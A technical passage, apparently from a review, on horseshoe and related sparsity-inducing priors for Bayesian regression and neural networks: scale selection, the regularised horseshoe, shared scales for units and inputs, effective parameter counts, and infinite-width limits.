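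Others estimate the scale from the data. Because a reliable p₀ may not be available, *Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage* (2025) sets the scale of its half-Cauchy prior on τ from preliminary runs of the sampler. Piironen and Vehtari are wary of plugging in a single maximum-likelihood value for τ, because the estimate can collapse to zero if very few coefficients are nonzero. Placing a prior around the estimate reduces that risk.

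A different approach is to put the prior on R², the proportion of the variation in y that the inputs explain. *R2 Priors for Grouped Variance Decomposition in High-dimensional Regression* (Aguilar, Kohns and colleagues, 2025) derives the total prior variance of the coefficients from a prior on R², then divides it among them. For D inputs and independent Gaussian priors with the same variance as the noise, the same calculation gives an R² of D/(D + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 inputs and 0.999 for 1,000. With many inputs, these Gaussian priors therefore imply that the inputs explain almost all the variation in y, much as adding units inflated the outputs of the unscaled networks in the previous section. *To select or not to select* (2026) found that models with a prior on R² could be expanded to the true size of 30 inputs without losing test performance, while models with independent Gaussian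 priors could not. For one choice of settings, the prior of Aguilar and colleagues gives each coefficient exactly a horseshoe distribution.

### Limiting the largest coefficients

The heavy tail that protects large effects from shrinkage causes problems when the data do not limit a coefficient's size. Logistic regression, for example, passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped function to give the probability of a class. If one input separates the two classes perfectly, the fit keeps improving, by ever smaller amounts, as its coefficient grows. The data therefore cannot rule out enormous values, and under the horseshoe's Cauchy-like tail the coefficient's posterior mean does not exist.

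Piironen and Vehtari solved this with the regularised horseshoe, which replaces λⱼ with λ̃ⱼ:

wⱼ | λⱼ, τ, c ~ N(0, τ²λ̃ⱼ²), with λ̃ⱼ² = c²λⱼ²/(c² + τ²λⱼ²).

The formula is easier to read as 1/(τ²λ̃ⱼ²) = 1/(τ²λⱼ²) + 1/c². It comes from multiplying the horseshoe's Gaussian by a second Gaussian, the slab, which has standard deviation c. The narrower of the two mostly determines the width of the product. With τ = 0.001 and c = 2, the standard deviations are as follows.

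| Local scale λ | Chance of a larger λ | Original standard deviation, τλ | Regularised standard deviation, τλ̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.0999 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 10 | 1.96 |

The prior treats small coefficients as before, but the standard deviation of the largest cannot exceed 2. As c goes to infinity, the prior becomes the original horseshoe.

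Piironen and Vehtari tested the regularised horseshoe on 30 simulated observations from two separable classes, with two informative inputs and 98 irrelevant ones. They sampled the posterior with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Under the original horseshoe, nearly 200 of the 4,000 retained steps were divergent, meaning that the simulated path became numerically unstable and the sampler may have missed part of the posterior. The regularised version kept the two informative coefficients within reasonable bounds and shrank the irrelevant ones as well as the original did. An earlier remedy, which gave the local scales lighter tails, had reduced the divergences but shrank the irrelevant coefficients much less.

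A slab of fixed width c = 2 was too narrow for the informative coefficients in that test. Piironen and Vehtari generally recommend placing a prior on c instead, c² ~ Inv-Gamma(ν/2, νs²/2). This gives large coefficients a Student-t prior with ν degrees of freedom and scale s, which constrains them less than a Gaussian would. They used ν = 4 and s = 2 in their experiments.

On the four cancer data sets, between 1% and 30% of the steps were divergent with the original horseshoe, and very few were with the regularised one, apart from one data set with a badly chosen τ₀. The regularised horseshoe's predictive accuracy was similar overall, slightly better on one data set and slightly worse on another, so its main benefit was more reliable computation. The slab did not remove the separate peaks that appear in the posterior when inputs are correlated. A sparse prior favours using only one input from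 a correlated group, and each possible choice can produce its own peak.

The slab also multiplies the effective number of parameters by about 1 − b, where b = 1/(1 + nc²/σ²). With n = 100 and σ = 1, an effective number of 10 falls to 9.98 when c = 2 and to 5 when c = 0.1. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Genetic Effect Sizes and PK Parameters* (2026) compensates by aiming for p₀/(1 − b) coefficients under the original horseshoe, and advises tuning c with short simulations from the prior and then rechecking the expected count.

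### Models without a formula for τ₀

The rule for τ₀ assumes a linear model with uncorrelated, standardised inputs and a horseshoe on every coefficient. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) warns against relying on the rule when these assumptions do not hold. They do not hold for the paper's model of treatment effects in patient subgroups, and the paper suggests choosing the scale based on plausible effect sizes.

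Neural networks fit the rule's assumptions less well, because the effect of one weight depends on the others. Arnstad and colleagues used the rule for networks with 16 hidden units, setting p₀ = 4 and replacing D with the number of inputs. For a network with ten inputs, this treats four of the inputs as relevant, but the network has 160 input weights. If each weight behaved like a regression coefficient with its own local scale, the same τ₀ would leave 64 of them active. The rule still gives a consistent starting point for comparing priors, but p₀ is no longer the number of weights expected to be active.

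They also extended the effective number of parameters to networks. They approximate the network as linear around one setting of the weights, then compare the information that the data provide about the weights with the precision of the prior. This gives a set of directions, each a combination of weights, and a ratio ω of data information to prior precision for each direction. The effective number is the sum of ω/(1 + ω). In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, each direction is a single coefficient and ω = z²λ², so the formula gives the original sum of 1 − κ. In a network, the result depends on which setting of the weights is used for the approximation.

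For models with no derived rule for setting τ, such as neural networks, Piironen and Vehtari advise drawing weights from the prior at several values of τ and counting how many fall below a threshold. They consider this crude but better than not thinking about the prior at all. For 1,000 weights with independent local scales and no slab, the expected number larger than 0.1 in absolute value is about 5 at τ = 0.001, 50 at τ = 0.01, 370 at τ = 0.1 and 830 at τ = 1. In a ReLU network, the threshold should apply to the product of a unit's input and output weights, because scaling the input weights up and the output weights down by the same factor can move individual weights across 0.1 without changing the function.

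## Which weights should shrink together?

In linear regression, setting one coefficient to zero removes one input from the model. To remove an input or a hidden unit from a neural network, the prior has to shrink many weights together. With ten inputs and one layer of 50 hidden units, these are the 50 weights leaving an input or the ten weights entering a hidden unit. The prior can shrink each group together by giving its weights a common local scale.

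For a network with D inputs and one hidden layer of H units, the main options are:

| Weights that share a local scale | Number of local scales | What disappears when one scale is near zero |
|---|---|---|
| None (a scale for every weight) | D × H | One connection between an input and a unit |
| All weights into a hidden unit | H | The unit's contribution to the function |
| All weights out of a hidden unit | H | The unit's contribution to the function |
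| All weights out of an input | D | The function's dependence on that input |

### Single connections and whole units

Weights that share a local scale are more likely to be small together, though the prior on each individual weight is still a horseshoe. In a unit with 100 inputs and τ = 0.01, each incoming weight has a 95% chance of lying within 0.1 of zero. The chance that all 100 are that small is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, if each has its own local scale, and about 83% if they share one.

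Ghosh and colleagues share a scale among the weights into each hidden unit:

wₖ | λₖ, τ ~ N(0, τ²λₖ² I).

Here wₖ contains unit k's incoming weights and its bias, and both scales have half-Cauchy priors. The identity matrix I means that the weights are independent given the scales. When λₖ is tiny, the input to the activation function is nearly zero for any reasonable input to the unit. ReLU and tanh map zero to zero, so the unit contributes almost nothing. If the bias had its own prior, the unit would still add a constant. The output weights have an ordinary Gaussian prior because the task fixes the number of outputs. Their common standard deviation has a half-Cauchy prior with scale 5.

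Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, share a scale among the weights leaving each unit, partly because deleting a whole unit makes the weight matrix smaller. Deleting scattered weights leaves the matrix the same shape, and the computer has to store the positions of the remaining weights. In the first layer, each group consists of the weights leaving one input, so their horseshoe network could also drop inputs. It kept 311 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) also gives each hidden unit a random variance for its outgoing weights, and treats many earlier sparsity-inducing models as special cases.

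A shared scale works badly when a group contains both useful and useless weights. Suppose a unit needs one incoming weight of size 1 and the other 49 can be zero. The shared standard deviation that makes these 50 values most probable is √(1/50), or about 0.14. This is too wide to hold the 49 useless weights close to zero, yet so narrow that the useful weight is about seven standard deviations from zero.

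### Moving a scale through a hidden unit

For a ReLU unit, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the scale applies to the incoming or the outgoing weights. For any positive s,

max(0, s·a) = s·max(0, a),

and therefore

v·max(0, s(ux + b)) = (sv)·max(0, ux + b).

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by s has the same effect as multiplying its outgoing weights by s. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) uses a general form of this identity, with a separate positive factor for every hidden unit.

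Two priors for a network with one hidden layer both start with standard Gaussian weights and biases. The first multiplies the incoming weights and biases by τλₖ, and the second multiplies the outgoing weights by τλₖ instead. By the identity, both priors produce the same distribution of functions. The exact posteriors over functions also agree, because the likelihood depends on the weights only through the function, but approximate posteriors can differ.

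The equivalence holds only if the scale s also multiplies the bias b. If s multiplies only the incoming weight u, the unit's bend moves from x = −b/u to x = −b/(su). With s = 0.01, a bend at x = 1 moves to x = 100. Near the origin, the unit is then either off or almost constant.

For tanh, scaling the incoming weights and bias has a different effect from scaling the outgoing weight. Scaling the incoming weights and bias changes how steeply the S-shaped curve rises, but its height stays between −1 and 1. Scaling the outgoing weight changes the height and leaves the shape alone. The difference hardly matters for units that the prior shrinks nearly to zero, because tanh(a) is close to a when a is small. It matters for the few units with very large scales. A large incoming scale turns the curve into a near-jump of limited height, while a large outgoing scale keeps its shape but can make it hundreds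 of times taller.

### How later layers can undo shrinkage

The same identity allows large weights in later layers to compensate for small weights in earlier ones. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024) proves a version for whole layers, in which multiplying each layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the function unchanged if the constants multiply to 1 and the biases change to match. With three hidden layers, for example, one can divide the first layer's weights by eight and double the weights in the other two hidden layers and the output layer. A small global scale in the first layer therefore does not guarantee small function values.

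Later layers can even restore the influence of a single input whose first-layer weights are tiny. Suppose the first hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ + 0.001x₂) and the second computes max(0, x₁). With output weights of 1,000 and −1,000, the network's output for positive inputs is exactly x₂, even though the only weight on x₂ is a thousand times smaller than the weights on x₁. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on the output weights makes this practically impossible. Under the wider prior of Ghosh and colleagues, the output weights' standard deviation exceeds 1,000 about 0.3% of the time.

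### Choosing inputs in intensive care

This problem matters most when people want to identify which inputs the network uses. Overweg, Popkes and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care* that keeping the first layer's weights small is not enough, because large weights deeper in the network might amplify irrelevant inputs. They use a horseshoe prior with one local scale per input, shared by all the weights leaving that input, and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on the later weights.

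They tested it by predicting which patients would die. The larger data set, from the American database MIMIC-III, had 17,903 cases and 17 inputs, mostly averages over the first 48 hours in intensive care. The smaller one, from the CENTER-TBI study of brain injuries, had 1,613 patients and 38 inputs. The networks had one hidden layer, with 50 units for MIMIC-III and 100 for CENTER-TBI. All the results come from tenfold cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of its training.

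| Model | MIMIC-III error | MIMIC-III AUROC | CENTER-TBI error | CENTER-TBI AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe network | 12.2% | 0.831 | 17.9% | 0.873 |
| Gaussian network | 12.3% | 0.830 | 19.5% | 0.869 |
| Linear model with horseshoe | 13.0% | 0.807 | 18.0% | 0.874 |

AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On MIMIC-III, both networks beat the linear model, but the choice of prior made almost no difference. Predicting that everyone survives would give an error of 13.5%. On CENTER-TBI, the horseshoe network had a lower error than the Gaussian one, but the standard errors were about one percentage point, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The linear horseshoe model did as well as the horseshoe network.

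The horseshoe was more clearly useful for choosing inputs. On MIMIC-III, its first-layer weights were either large or orders of magnitude smaller, which made it easy to choose a cutoff. The Gaussian network's weights had no such gap. When Overweg and colleagues retrained the horseshoe network without the inputs below the cutoff, its performance did not change.

The network kept blood pH, which the linear horseshoe model dropped. The researchers suggest this is because both high and low pH are dangerous, a pattern a straight line cannot represent. The network dropped the total score on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, but kept the three component scores that make it up. On CENTER-TBI, it kept 11 of the 38 inputs, including six of the ten in IMPACT, an established model for predicting the outcome of brain injuries.

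An input can matter medically even if the network drops it. Both horseshoe models ignored capillary refill time, which clinicians expected to be relevant but which was missing for nearly all the MIMIC-III patients. They also ignored episodes of low blood pressure in CENTER-TBI, probably because staff often fail to recognise them. The prior can only identify inputs that are unnecessary for prediction from the data as recorded.

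### Dividing a unit's variance among its inputs

A scale for each input cannot remove a unit, and a scale for each unit cannot pick out the few inputs that the unit needs. Arnstad and colleagues address the second problem with the Dirichlet scale mixture prior. Each hidden unit has a variance budget, which the prior divides at random among its incoming weights. For the weight uₖⱼ from input j to unit k,

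uₖⱼ | τ, λₖ, ξₖⱼ ~ N(0, τ²λₖ²ξₖⱼ), with (ξₖ₁, ξₖ₂, …) ~ Dirichlet(α, …, α).

A Dirichlet draw consists of positive shares ξ that add up to 1, so the variances of the weights into unit k add up to τ²λₖ². A small λₖ switches off the whole unit, while a small share weakens only one connection. With D inputs the average share is 1/D, so adding inputs lowers the average variance per weight and leaves the total unchanged.

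The concentration α controls how evenly the prior divides the budget among the D inputs. The expected sum of the squared shares is (α + 1)/(Dα + 1). It would be 1 if one input always received everything and 1/D if all inputs received equal shares. For ten inputs, it is 0.55 at α = 0.1, 0.18 at α = 1 and 0.11 at α = 10, the same as if the budget were divided equally among about 1.8, 5.5 and 9.2 inputs.

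As α goes to infinity, every share approaches 1/D. If λₖ has a half-Cauchy prior, the limit is the horseshoe with one scale per unit, except that the global scale is τ/√D. If every weight has its own half-Cauchy scale instead of λₖ, the limit is the ordinary horseshoe.

Arnstad and colleagues consider two priors for λₖ, both with a slab to limit the largest values. The first is the half-Cauchy, which gives the Dirichlet horseshoe. The second is a half-Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which exceeds 10 only 0.2% of the time, compared with 6% for the half-Cauchy. Without the slab, the density of the shrinkage factor κ at κ = 0 is infinite under the half-Cauchy but zero under the half-Student-t, so the half-Student-t leaves very few weights almost unshrunk.

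They describe the inputs to a unit as competing for variance. For a fixed budget this is true, because a larger share for one input leaves less for the others. But the budget is random too, and a large budget raises all the variances together. Whether two variances in a unit tend to move in opposite directions depends on the regularised squared scale λ̃ₖ². The covariance between them is negative only if

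Var(λ̃ₖ²) / E(λ̃ₖ²)² < 1/(Dα).

With ten inputs, the limit on the right is 1 at α = 0.1 and 0.1 at α = 1. A heavy-tailed prior on λₖ can easily push the variation in the budget above this limit, and the variances then tend to rise and fall together. A narrower slab reduces that variation, which favours competition between them. In a check on simulated data, drawing the shares independently, so that they no longer had to add up to 1, hardly changed the predictions.

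Each unit has its own Dirichlet draw, so under the prior, units drop inputs independently of one another. With ten inputs and α = 0.1, a given input has a 62% chance of receiving less than 1% of one unit's budget. In a network of 16 units, the size Arnstad and colleagues used, the chance that this happens in every unit is about one in 2,000. If the fitted network ignores an input, the agreement among its units must therefore come mostly from the data.

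### From a shrinkage factor to a shrinkage matrix

Arnstad and colleagues derive their effective number of parameters for networks from a matrix version of the shrinkage factor κ. In their linear approximation of the network, a small change in uₖⱼ changes the output at data point i by

vₖ φ′(aᵢₖ) xᵢⱼ

times that change, where aᵢₖ is the number entering unit k's activation and φ′ is the slope of the activation there. The matrix J collects these derivatives, with one row for each data point and one column for each input weight.

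The model is now a linear regression on the input weights. The information in the data is S = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ is the noise covariance, enlarged to allow for uncertainty about the biases and output weights. P is a diagonal matrix that contains the inverse of each weight's prior variance. The posterior mean is the least-squares estimate multiplied by the shrinkage matrix

K = (P + S)⁻¹S.

With one weight, K is the number S/(P + S), which equals 1 − κ. With many weights, the trace of K (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the effective number of parameters.

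A small network shows why one should not read the diagonal entries separately. It has two ReLU units with no biases and output weights fixed at 1, so for positive inputs and positive input weights it computes f(x) = (u₁ + u₂)x. Both input weights have a prior variance of 1, and the sum of the squared inputs is nine times the noise variance. Every entry of S is then 9, and every entry of K is 9/19, or about 0.47.

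The prior removes only 5% of the slope u₁ + u₂, which is all that the data can measure, although the diagonal seems to show that it removes about half of each weight. The data contain no information about the difference u₁ − u₂, which therefore stays at its prior. The trace is 0.95, so the two weights count as slightly less than one parameter.

If the prior variance of u₂ falls to 0.01, the trace changes only to 0.90, but unit 1 accounts for 99% of the fitted slope. The data determine which combinations of weights matter to the fit, and the prior's scales determine how the network divides each combination among individual weights.

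Arnstad and colleagues argue that S is nearly block-diagonal, with one block for each hidden unit, because each unit depends only on its own incoming weights. Many of these combinations would then involve only one unit's weights. The two-unit example shows that this reason is not enough, because both units respond to the same data and the entries of S linking them are as large as the others. The argument is more convincing when different units are active on different parts of the data.

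Later layers can undo shrinkage through the factor vₖ in the derivative. If the output weight is known, the information about a unit's incoming weights grows with vₖ². Suppose an incoming weight has a prior variance of 0.01 and the sum of the squared inputs is 100 times the noise variance. The prior then shrinks the least-squares estimate by half when the output weight is 1, but by only 1% when it is 10.

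In linear regression with fixed scales, shrinkage weakens as data accumulate. The bounds that Arnstad and colleagues derive for networks do not guarantee this. The upper bound on the ratio of data information to prior precision grows in proportion to the sample size n, but the lower bound levels off, because changes in biases and output weights may explain the same variation in the data.

### Where the linear approximation misleads

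The derivatives describe only small changes around the chosen weights. A ReLU unit that is off at every data point has derivatives of zero, so its weights add nothing to the trace, even if a moderate change in its bias would switch it on. A steep tanh unit can also add almost nothing, even if it produces a large jump between two data points, because the slope of tanh is only about 0.0002 once the input to the activation reaches 5. Arnstad and colleagues repeat the calculation at each of 4,000 posterior draws, which shows how much the count varies with the chosen weights but does not remove this problem.

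In ReLU networks, rescaling the weights can also change the result without changing the function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows this for a related method that fits a Gaussian around the best weights and chooses the prior's precision (the inverse of its variance) from the data. Its example is a network with one unit, f(x) = v·max(0, ux). If both weights are 1 and the sum of the squared inputs equals the noise variance, the paper's formula gives a precision of 0.41. Doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged but lowers the precision to 0.22 and changes the error bands.

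Pal and Rai solve this by rescaling every unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before applying the method. A horseshoe can partly compensate without this step. If the local scale doubles along with the incoming weights, P and S both fall by a factor of four, and the trace stays the same. But under the half-Cauchy prior the scale need not follow the weights exactly, so two posterior draws with the same function can still give different effective numbers of parameters.

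## What random functions come from very wide networks with sparse weights?

The kind of random function a very wide network produces depends on how the prior divides the output's variance among the hidden units. If every unit's share is tiny, the function is close to a draw from a Gaussian process. If a few units account for most of the variance however wide the network becomes, the limit is not a Gaussian process. A horseshoe prior can produce this non-Gaussian limit, but only if its global scale falls at the right rate as units are added.

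### The Gaussian-process limit

The central limit theorem is the usual explanation for why very wide networks produce Gaussian processes. The sum of many independent random terms of comparable size is approximately Gaussian, and the output f(x) is such a sum, with one term per hidden unit. The theorem also applies jointly to the outputs at several inputs, as a Gaussian process requires.

*Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2020) derives the limit in a way that also shows when it can fail. In a ReLU network with standard Gaussian input weights and biases and an output-weight variance of 1/H, let hₖ be the output of unit k at x = 1. Given the hₖ, f(1) is exactly Gaussian with variance (1/H) Σ hₖ², because it is a weighted sum of the Gaussian output weights.

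This variance is random because it depends on the hidden units. It is an average of H independent terms with mean 1, so it concentrates around 1 as the width H grows. Its standard deviation is 0.71 with 10 units, 0.22 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. In the infinite-width limit, the variance is 1 and f(1) is Gaussian.

The covariance between f(x) and f(x′) also converges to the average of φ(ux + b)φ(ux′ + b) over the prior. Every function sample then comes from the same Gaussian process, so the prior fixes in advance how closely the outputs at two inputs tend to resemble each other.

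The averaging works only if each term is small compared with the sum. Suppose a single unit accounts for 60% of the total variance of the output weights. A ReLU unit is off at x = 1 half the time, so the variance of f(1) depends heavily on whether that unit is on, even if we add more small units.

### A random variance for every unit

In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Hoil Lee, Fadhel Ayed and colleagues worked out what replaces the Gaussian process. In their model, the weights leaving hidden unit k share a random variance θₖ, which is τ²λₖ² under the horseshoe. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the results also apply when the scale √θₖ multiplies the unit's incoming weights and bias instead, because the network computes the same function either way.

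They assume that the variances are independent and identically distributed, and that their sum converges to a finite random total as H grows. The distribution of each θₖ may change with H. A classical theorem then restricts the total to the form

θ₁ + … + θ_H → a + θ₍₁₎ + θ₍₂₎ + …

The constant a is the combined variance of many units whose individual variances shrink to zero as the network widens. The other terms are the variances of the units that keep a nonzero variance in the limit. These variances are the points of a Poisson process on the positive line, so the number in any interval has a Poisson distribution, and the numbers in separate intervals are independent. The Lévy measure ρ gives the expected number of points in each interval. There can be infinitely many points near zero, provided that their sum is finite.

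If every unit has a variance of 1/H, then a = 1 and ρ is zero. Suppose instead that a spike-and-slab prior gives each unit a variance of 1 with probability 2/H and zero otherwise. The number of active units then approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and a = 0. About 14% of the networks have no active units. At a given input, each active ReLU unit outputs zero half the time, so the network's output is exactly zero with probability 37%.

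For one hidden layer and no output bias, the covariance of the limiting function is

K(x, x′) = a E[φ(ux + b)φ(ux′ + b)] + Σⱼ θ₍ⱼ₎ φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′),

where φⱼ(x) is the output of the j-th visible unit. The part multiplied by a is the fixed covariance of the Gaussian-process limit. The sum is random, because it depends on which visible units the prior happens to draw.

The limit is a Gaussian process if ρ is zero in every hidden layer, and a mixture of Gaussian processes otherwise. Sampling from the mixture means drawing a random covariance, then drawing a function from the Gaussian process with that covariance. The data can therefore favour some covariances over others, which a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance does not allow. Lee, Ayed and colleagues proved the limit for ReLU networks at a single input with all the layers widening together. Their proof for several inputs widens one layer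 at a time.

A network can have a random covariance without being sparse. If the output layer is Gaussian except for a prior on its global scale, the whole covariance is multiplied by a random number, which gives a mixture of Gaussian processes. Each unit's share of the variance still vanishes as the width grows.

### Which priors stay sparse

The constant a and the measure ρ can be used to test any prior with a random variance per unit. Lee, Ayed and colleagues derived both for many priors in the literature. The table uses their formulas to show how many units are expected to keep a variance above each of three levels as the width goes to infinity. The expected total variance approaches 2 for every prior in the table except the two horseshoes.

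| Prior on a unit's variance | a | Units above 0.01 | Units above 0.5 | Units above 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, 2/H | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gaussian process |
| Group lasso (gamma) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gaussian process |
| Inverse gamma, shape 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gaussian process |
| Spike-and-slab, active with probability 2/H | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Mixture |
| Beta(2/H, 1) | 0 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0 | Mixture |
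| Horseshoe, τ = π/(2H) | 0 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.3 | Mixture |
| Regularised horseshoe, same τ, c = 2 | 0 | 10 | 1.3 | 0 | Mixture |

The group lasso penalizes the length of each unit's vector of outgoing weights, and people use it to remove whole units. With a single output, the corresponding prior is a Laplace distribution on each output weight. Its most probable weights can be exactly zero, but in a very wide network it produces the same random functions as a Gaussian prior.

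The reason is the law of large numbers. Under the group-lasso and inverse-gamma priors in the table, each θₖ is a random number with a finite mean, divided by H. As H grows, the sum of these terms approaches a constant and the largest term approaches zero. Convergence is slow for the inverse gamma with shape 2 because its tail is fairly heavy. The largest unit typically accounts for about 2% of the total variance with 1,000 units and 0.2% with 100,000.

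With suitable scaling, an inverse-gamma prior with a shape below 1 stays sparse because its mean is infinite. The horseshoe stays sparse for the same reason, since the square of a half-Cauchy variable has an infinite mean. Spike-and-slab and beta priors, which have no heavy tail, stay sparse because the chance that a unit has a sizeable variance falls in proportion to 1/H, so the expected number of such units stays the same.

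The tall peak of the horseshoe density at zero does not affect this limit. Lee, Ayed and colleagues list several other distributions for the unit variances, including the Pareto, that give the same limit because their tails fall at the same rate. The shrinking global scale pushes all but the largest draws towards zero, whatever their exact distribution.

### How fast the global scale must fall

With fixed scales, a horseshoe network's outputs grow much faster with width than a Gaussian network's. Each local scale is half-Cauchy and exceeds a large value t with probability of about 2/(πt), so the largest of H local scales is typically around 2H/π. Its square is of order H², and so is the sum of all the squares, so the spread of the output grows like H, compared with √H for Gaussian weights.

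The standard deviation of the horseshoe network's output is infinite, so the table compares the median absolute value of f(1). It uses the earlier ReLU network, with standard Gaussian input weights and biases. The horseshoe columns use the limiting distribution, which is Cauchy with scale 0.45τH.

| Hidden units | Gaussian, variance 1 | Horseshoe, τ = 1 | Horseshoe, τ = 1/√H | Horseshoe, τ = 1/H |
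|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 45 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 450 | 14 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 4,500 | 45 | 0.45 |

Neal's division by √H is therefore too weak for the horseshoe, and the global scale has to fall like 1/H. In linear regression, the rule for τ₀ also makes it fall almost in proportion to one over the number of candidate coefficients if the expected number of active ones stays fixed.

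The activation function matters if the scale multiplies the incoming weights. If a tanh network has horseshoe incoming weights, a fixed τ and output weights of variance 1, the spread of its output grows only like √H, because tanh is bounded.

A slab also slows the growth by capping each unit's variance at c². For a fixed τ, the spread of a wide ReLU network then grows like √H, and dividing by √H gives a Gaussian process again. If τ falls like 1/H instead, the limit stays sparse and the total variance has a finite mean, cτH. With c = 2 and τ = 1/H, that mean is 2 at large widths.

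### How much the largest units hold

With τ = π/(2H), the expected number of units with variance above x is 1/√x. On average, one unit has variance above 1, two above 1/4 and three above 1/9, so the j-th largest variance is typically about 1/j². These values add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. The unit with the largest variance therefore accounts for about 61% of the total, and the top ten for about 94%, whether the network has a thousand units or a million.

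Draws vary a good deal around these typical values. The exact limit for the j-th largest variance is 1/Gⱼ², where Gⱼ is the sum of j independent exponential random numbers with mean 1. The largest variance has a median of 2.1 but exceeds 100 in about a tenth of networks, and on average it makes up 63% of the total.

If the output weights of a network with H hidden units have Gaussian priors with variance 1/H, the median size of the largest weight falls from 0.11 with 1,000 units to 0.014 with 100,000. Under the horseshoe, it stays near 1.15 at both widths. A unit with an output weight this large can represent a feature, which Neal found impossible in the Gaussian limit.

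Other priors divide the variance differently. Under the spike-and-slab prior in the table of limits, all active units have the same variance. Under the Beta(2/H, 1) prior, the variances fall exponentially, with each typically about 0.6 times the next larger one. Lee, Ayed and colleagues also describe a family in which θₖ has a Beta(β/H, β/2) distribution, which moves gradually from a sparse limit towards a Gaussian process as β increases. The total variance has a mean of 2 for every β, but its own variance is 4/(2 + β), which falls from 1.33 at β = 1 to 0.004 at β = 1,000, where the covariance is almost fixed.

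### Heavy tails and dependent outputs

At any one input, the output of the limiting horseshoe network has a Cauchy distribution. Its absolute value exceeds 100 times the median absolute value about 0.6% of the time, which would practically never happen with a Gaussian output. Each extra horseshoe layer makes the tail heavier by only a logarithmic factor. A single horseshoe layer gives the output of a deep ReLU network a power-law tail, even if the other layers have Gaussian weights.

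In the mixture, two outputs of the same network are uncorrelated but still dependent, whereas in the Gaussian-process limit they become independent. They tend to be large together in the mixture because they share the same few important units. If one output of the horseshoe network exceeds 100 times its median absolute value, the other does too with a probability of about 59%.

Lee, Ayed and colleagues checked this by drawing 5,000 random networks with two outputs and computing the correlation between the squared outputs. As the number of units rose from 100 to 2,000, the correlation fell from 0.020 to 0.002 for equal variances and from 0.114 to 0.005 for the inverse gamma. For the beta prior it barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.30. For the horseshoe it varied between 0.25 and 0.995 with no clear trend. The square of a Cauchy variable has no finite variance, so the true correlation is undefined.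 The horseshoe figures are therefore poor evidence of dependence, although the theory establishes it.

### Independent heavy-tailed weights

Networks without shared scales can also produce heavy-tailed outputs. A symmetric stable distribution keeps its shape when independent copies are added. The sum of H copies is H^(1/α) times as wide as one copy, where α is an index between 0 and 2. This factor is √H for the Gaussian (α = 2) and H for the Cauchy (α = 1).

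Favaro and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that deep networks with independent stable weights and biases also have an infinite-width limit if one divides each sum over a layer's units by H^(1/α). The limit is a stable process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint stable distribution. The result holds even if all the layers widen together.

*α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that weights from any symmetric distribution with a matching tail give the same kind of limit, even if they are not exactly stable. The main theorem requires stable biases and a bounded activation such as tanh. It covers the ordinary horseshoe with a separate local scale for every weight, because the tails of that prior's density fall at the same rate as a Cauchy's.

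In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden unit has only one output weight, so a local scale for each unit is the same as a local scale for each weight. The two priors differ when a unit has several outgoing weights. If the weights are independent, a unit with a huge weight to one output almost never has a huge weight to another, so the outputs become independent as the width goes to infinity. When one output exceeds 100 times its median absolute value, the chance that the other does too is 0.6% with independent weights, compared with 59% with a shared scale. Independent heavy-tailed weights can therefore preserve important connections, but a shared scale is needed to preserve units that matter to the whole next layer.

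ReLU causes a further difficulty when both the incoming and outgoing weights are heavy-tailed. The 2020 theorem covers only activations that grow more slowly than a straight line, which excludes ReLU. Jung and colleagues give a counterexample for ReLU in which each unit contributes the product of two heavy-tailed weights. The probability that this product exceeds z in absolute value is ½z^(−α)(1 + α ln z). Because of the logarithm, the sum over H units still grows with H after it is divided by H^(1/α).

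Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2023), in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*, proved that dividing by (H ln H)^(1/α) works for one hidden layer without biases. For Cauchy weights and 1,000 units, the logarithm adds a factor of 6.9. Their formula for the limit implies that the random function has a very simple form:

f(x) = Σᵢ [Aᵢ max(0, xᵢ) + Bᵢ max(0, −xᵢ)],

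where i runs over the inputs and the Aᵢ and Bᵢ are independent stable random numbers. Each input contributes a line with one bend at zero, and the inputs do not interact. This happens because the units that dominate the sum have very large incoming weight vectors, and a heavy-tailed vector that large usually owes its size to a single weight. The horseshoe example above has Gaussian incoming weights, so it needs no logarithm and its units can still combine inputs.

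When a very wide network is trained by gradient descent, a kernel determines how a training step on one example changes the prediction at another. This kernel is fixed if the initial weights are Gaussian, but Favaro and colleagues proved that with stable initial weights it remains random in the infinite-width limit.

### Pruning a wide random network

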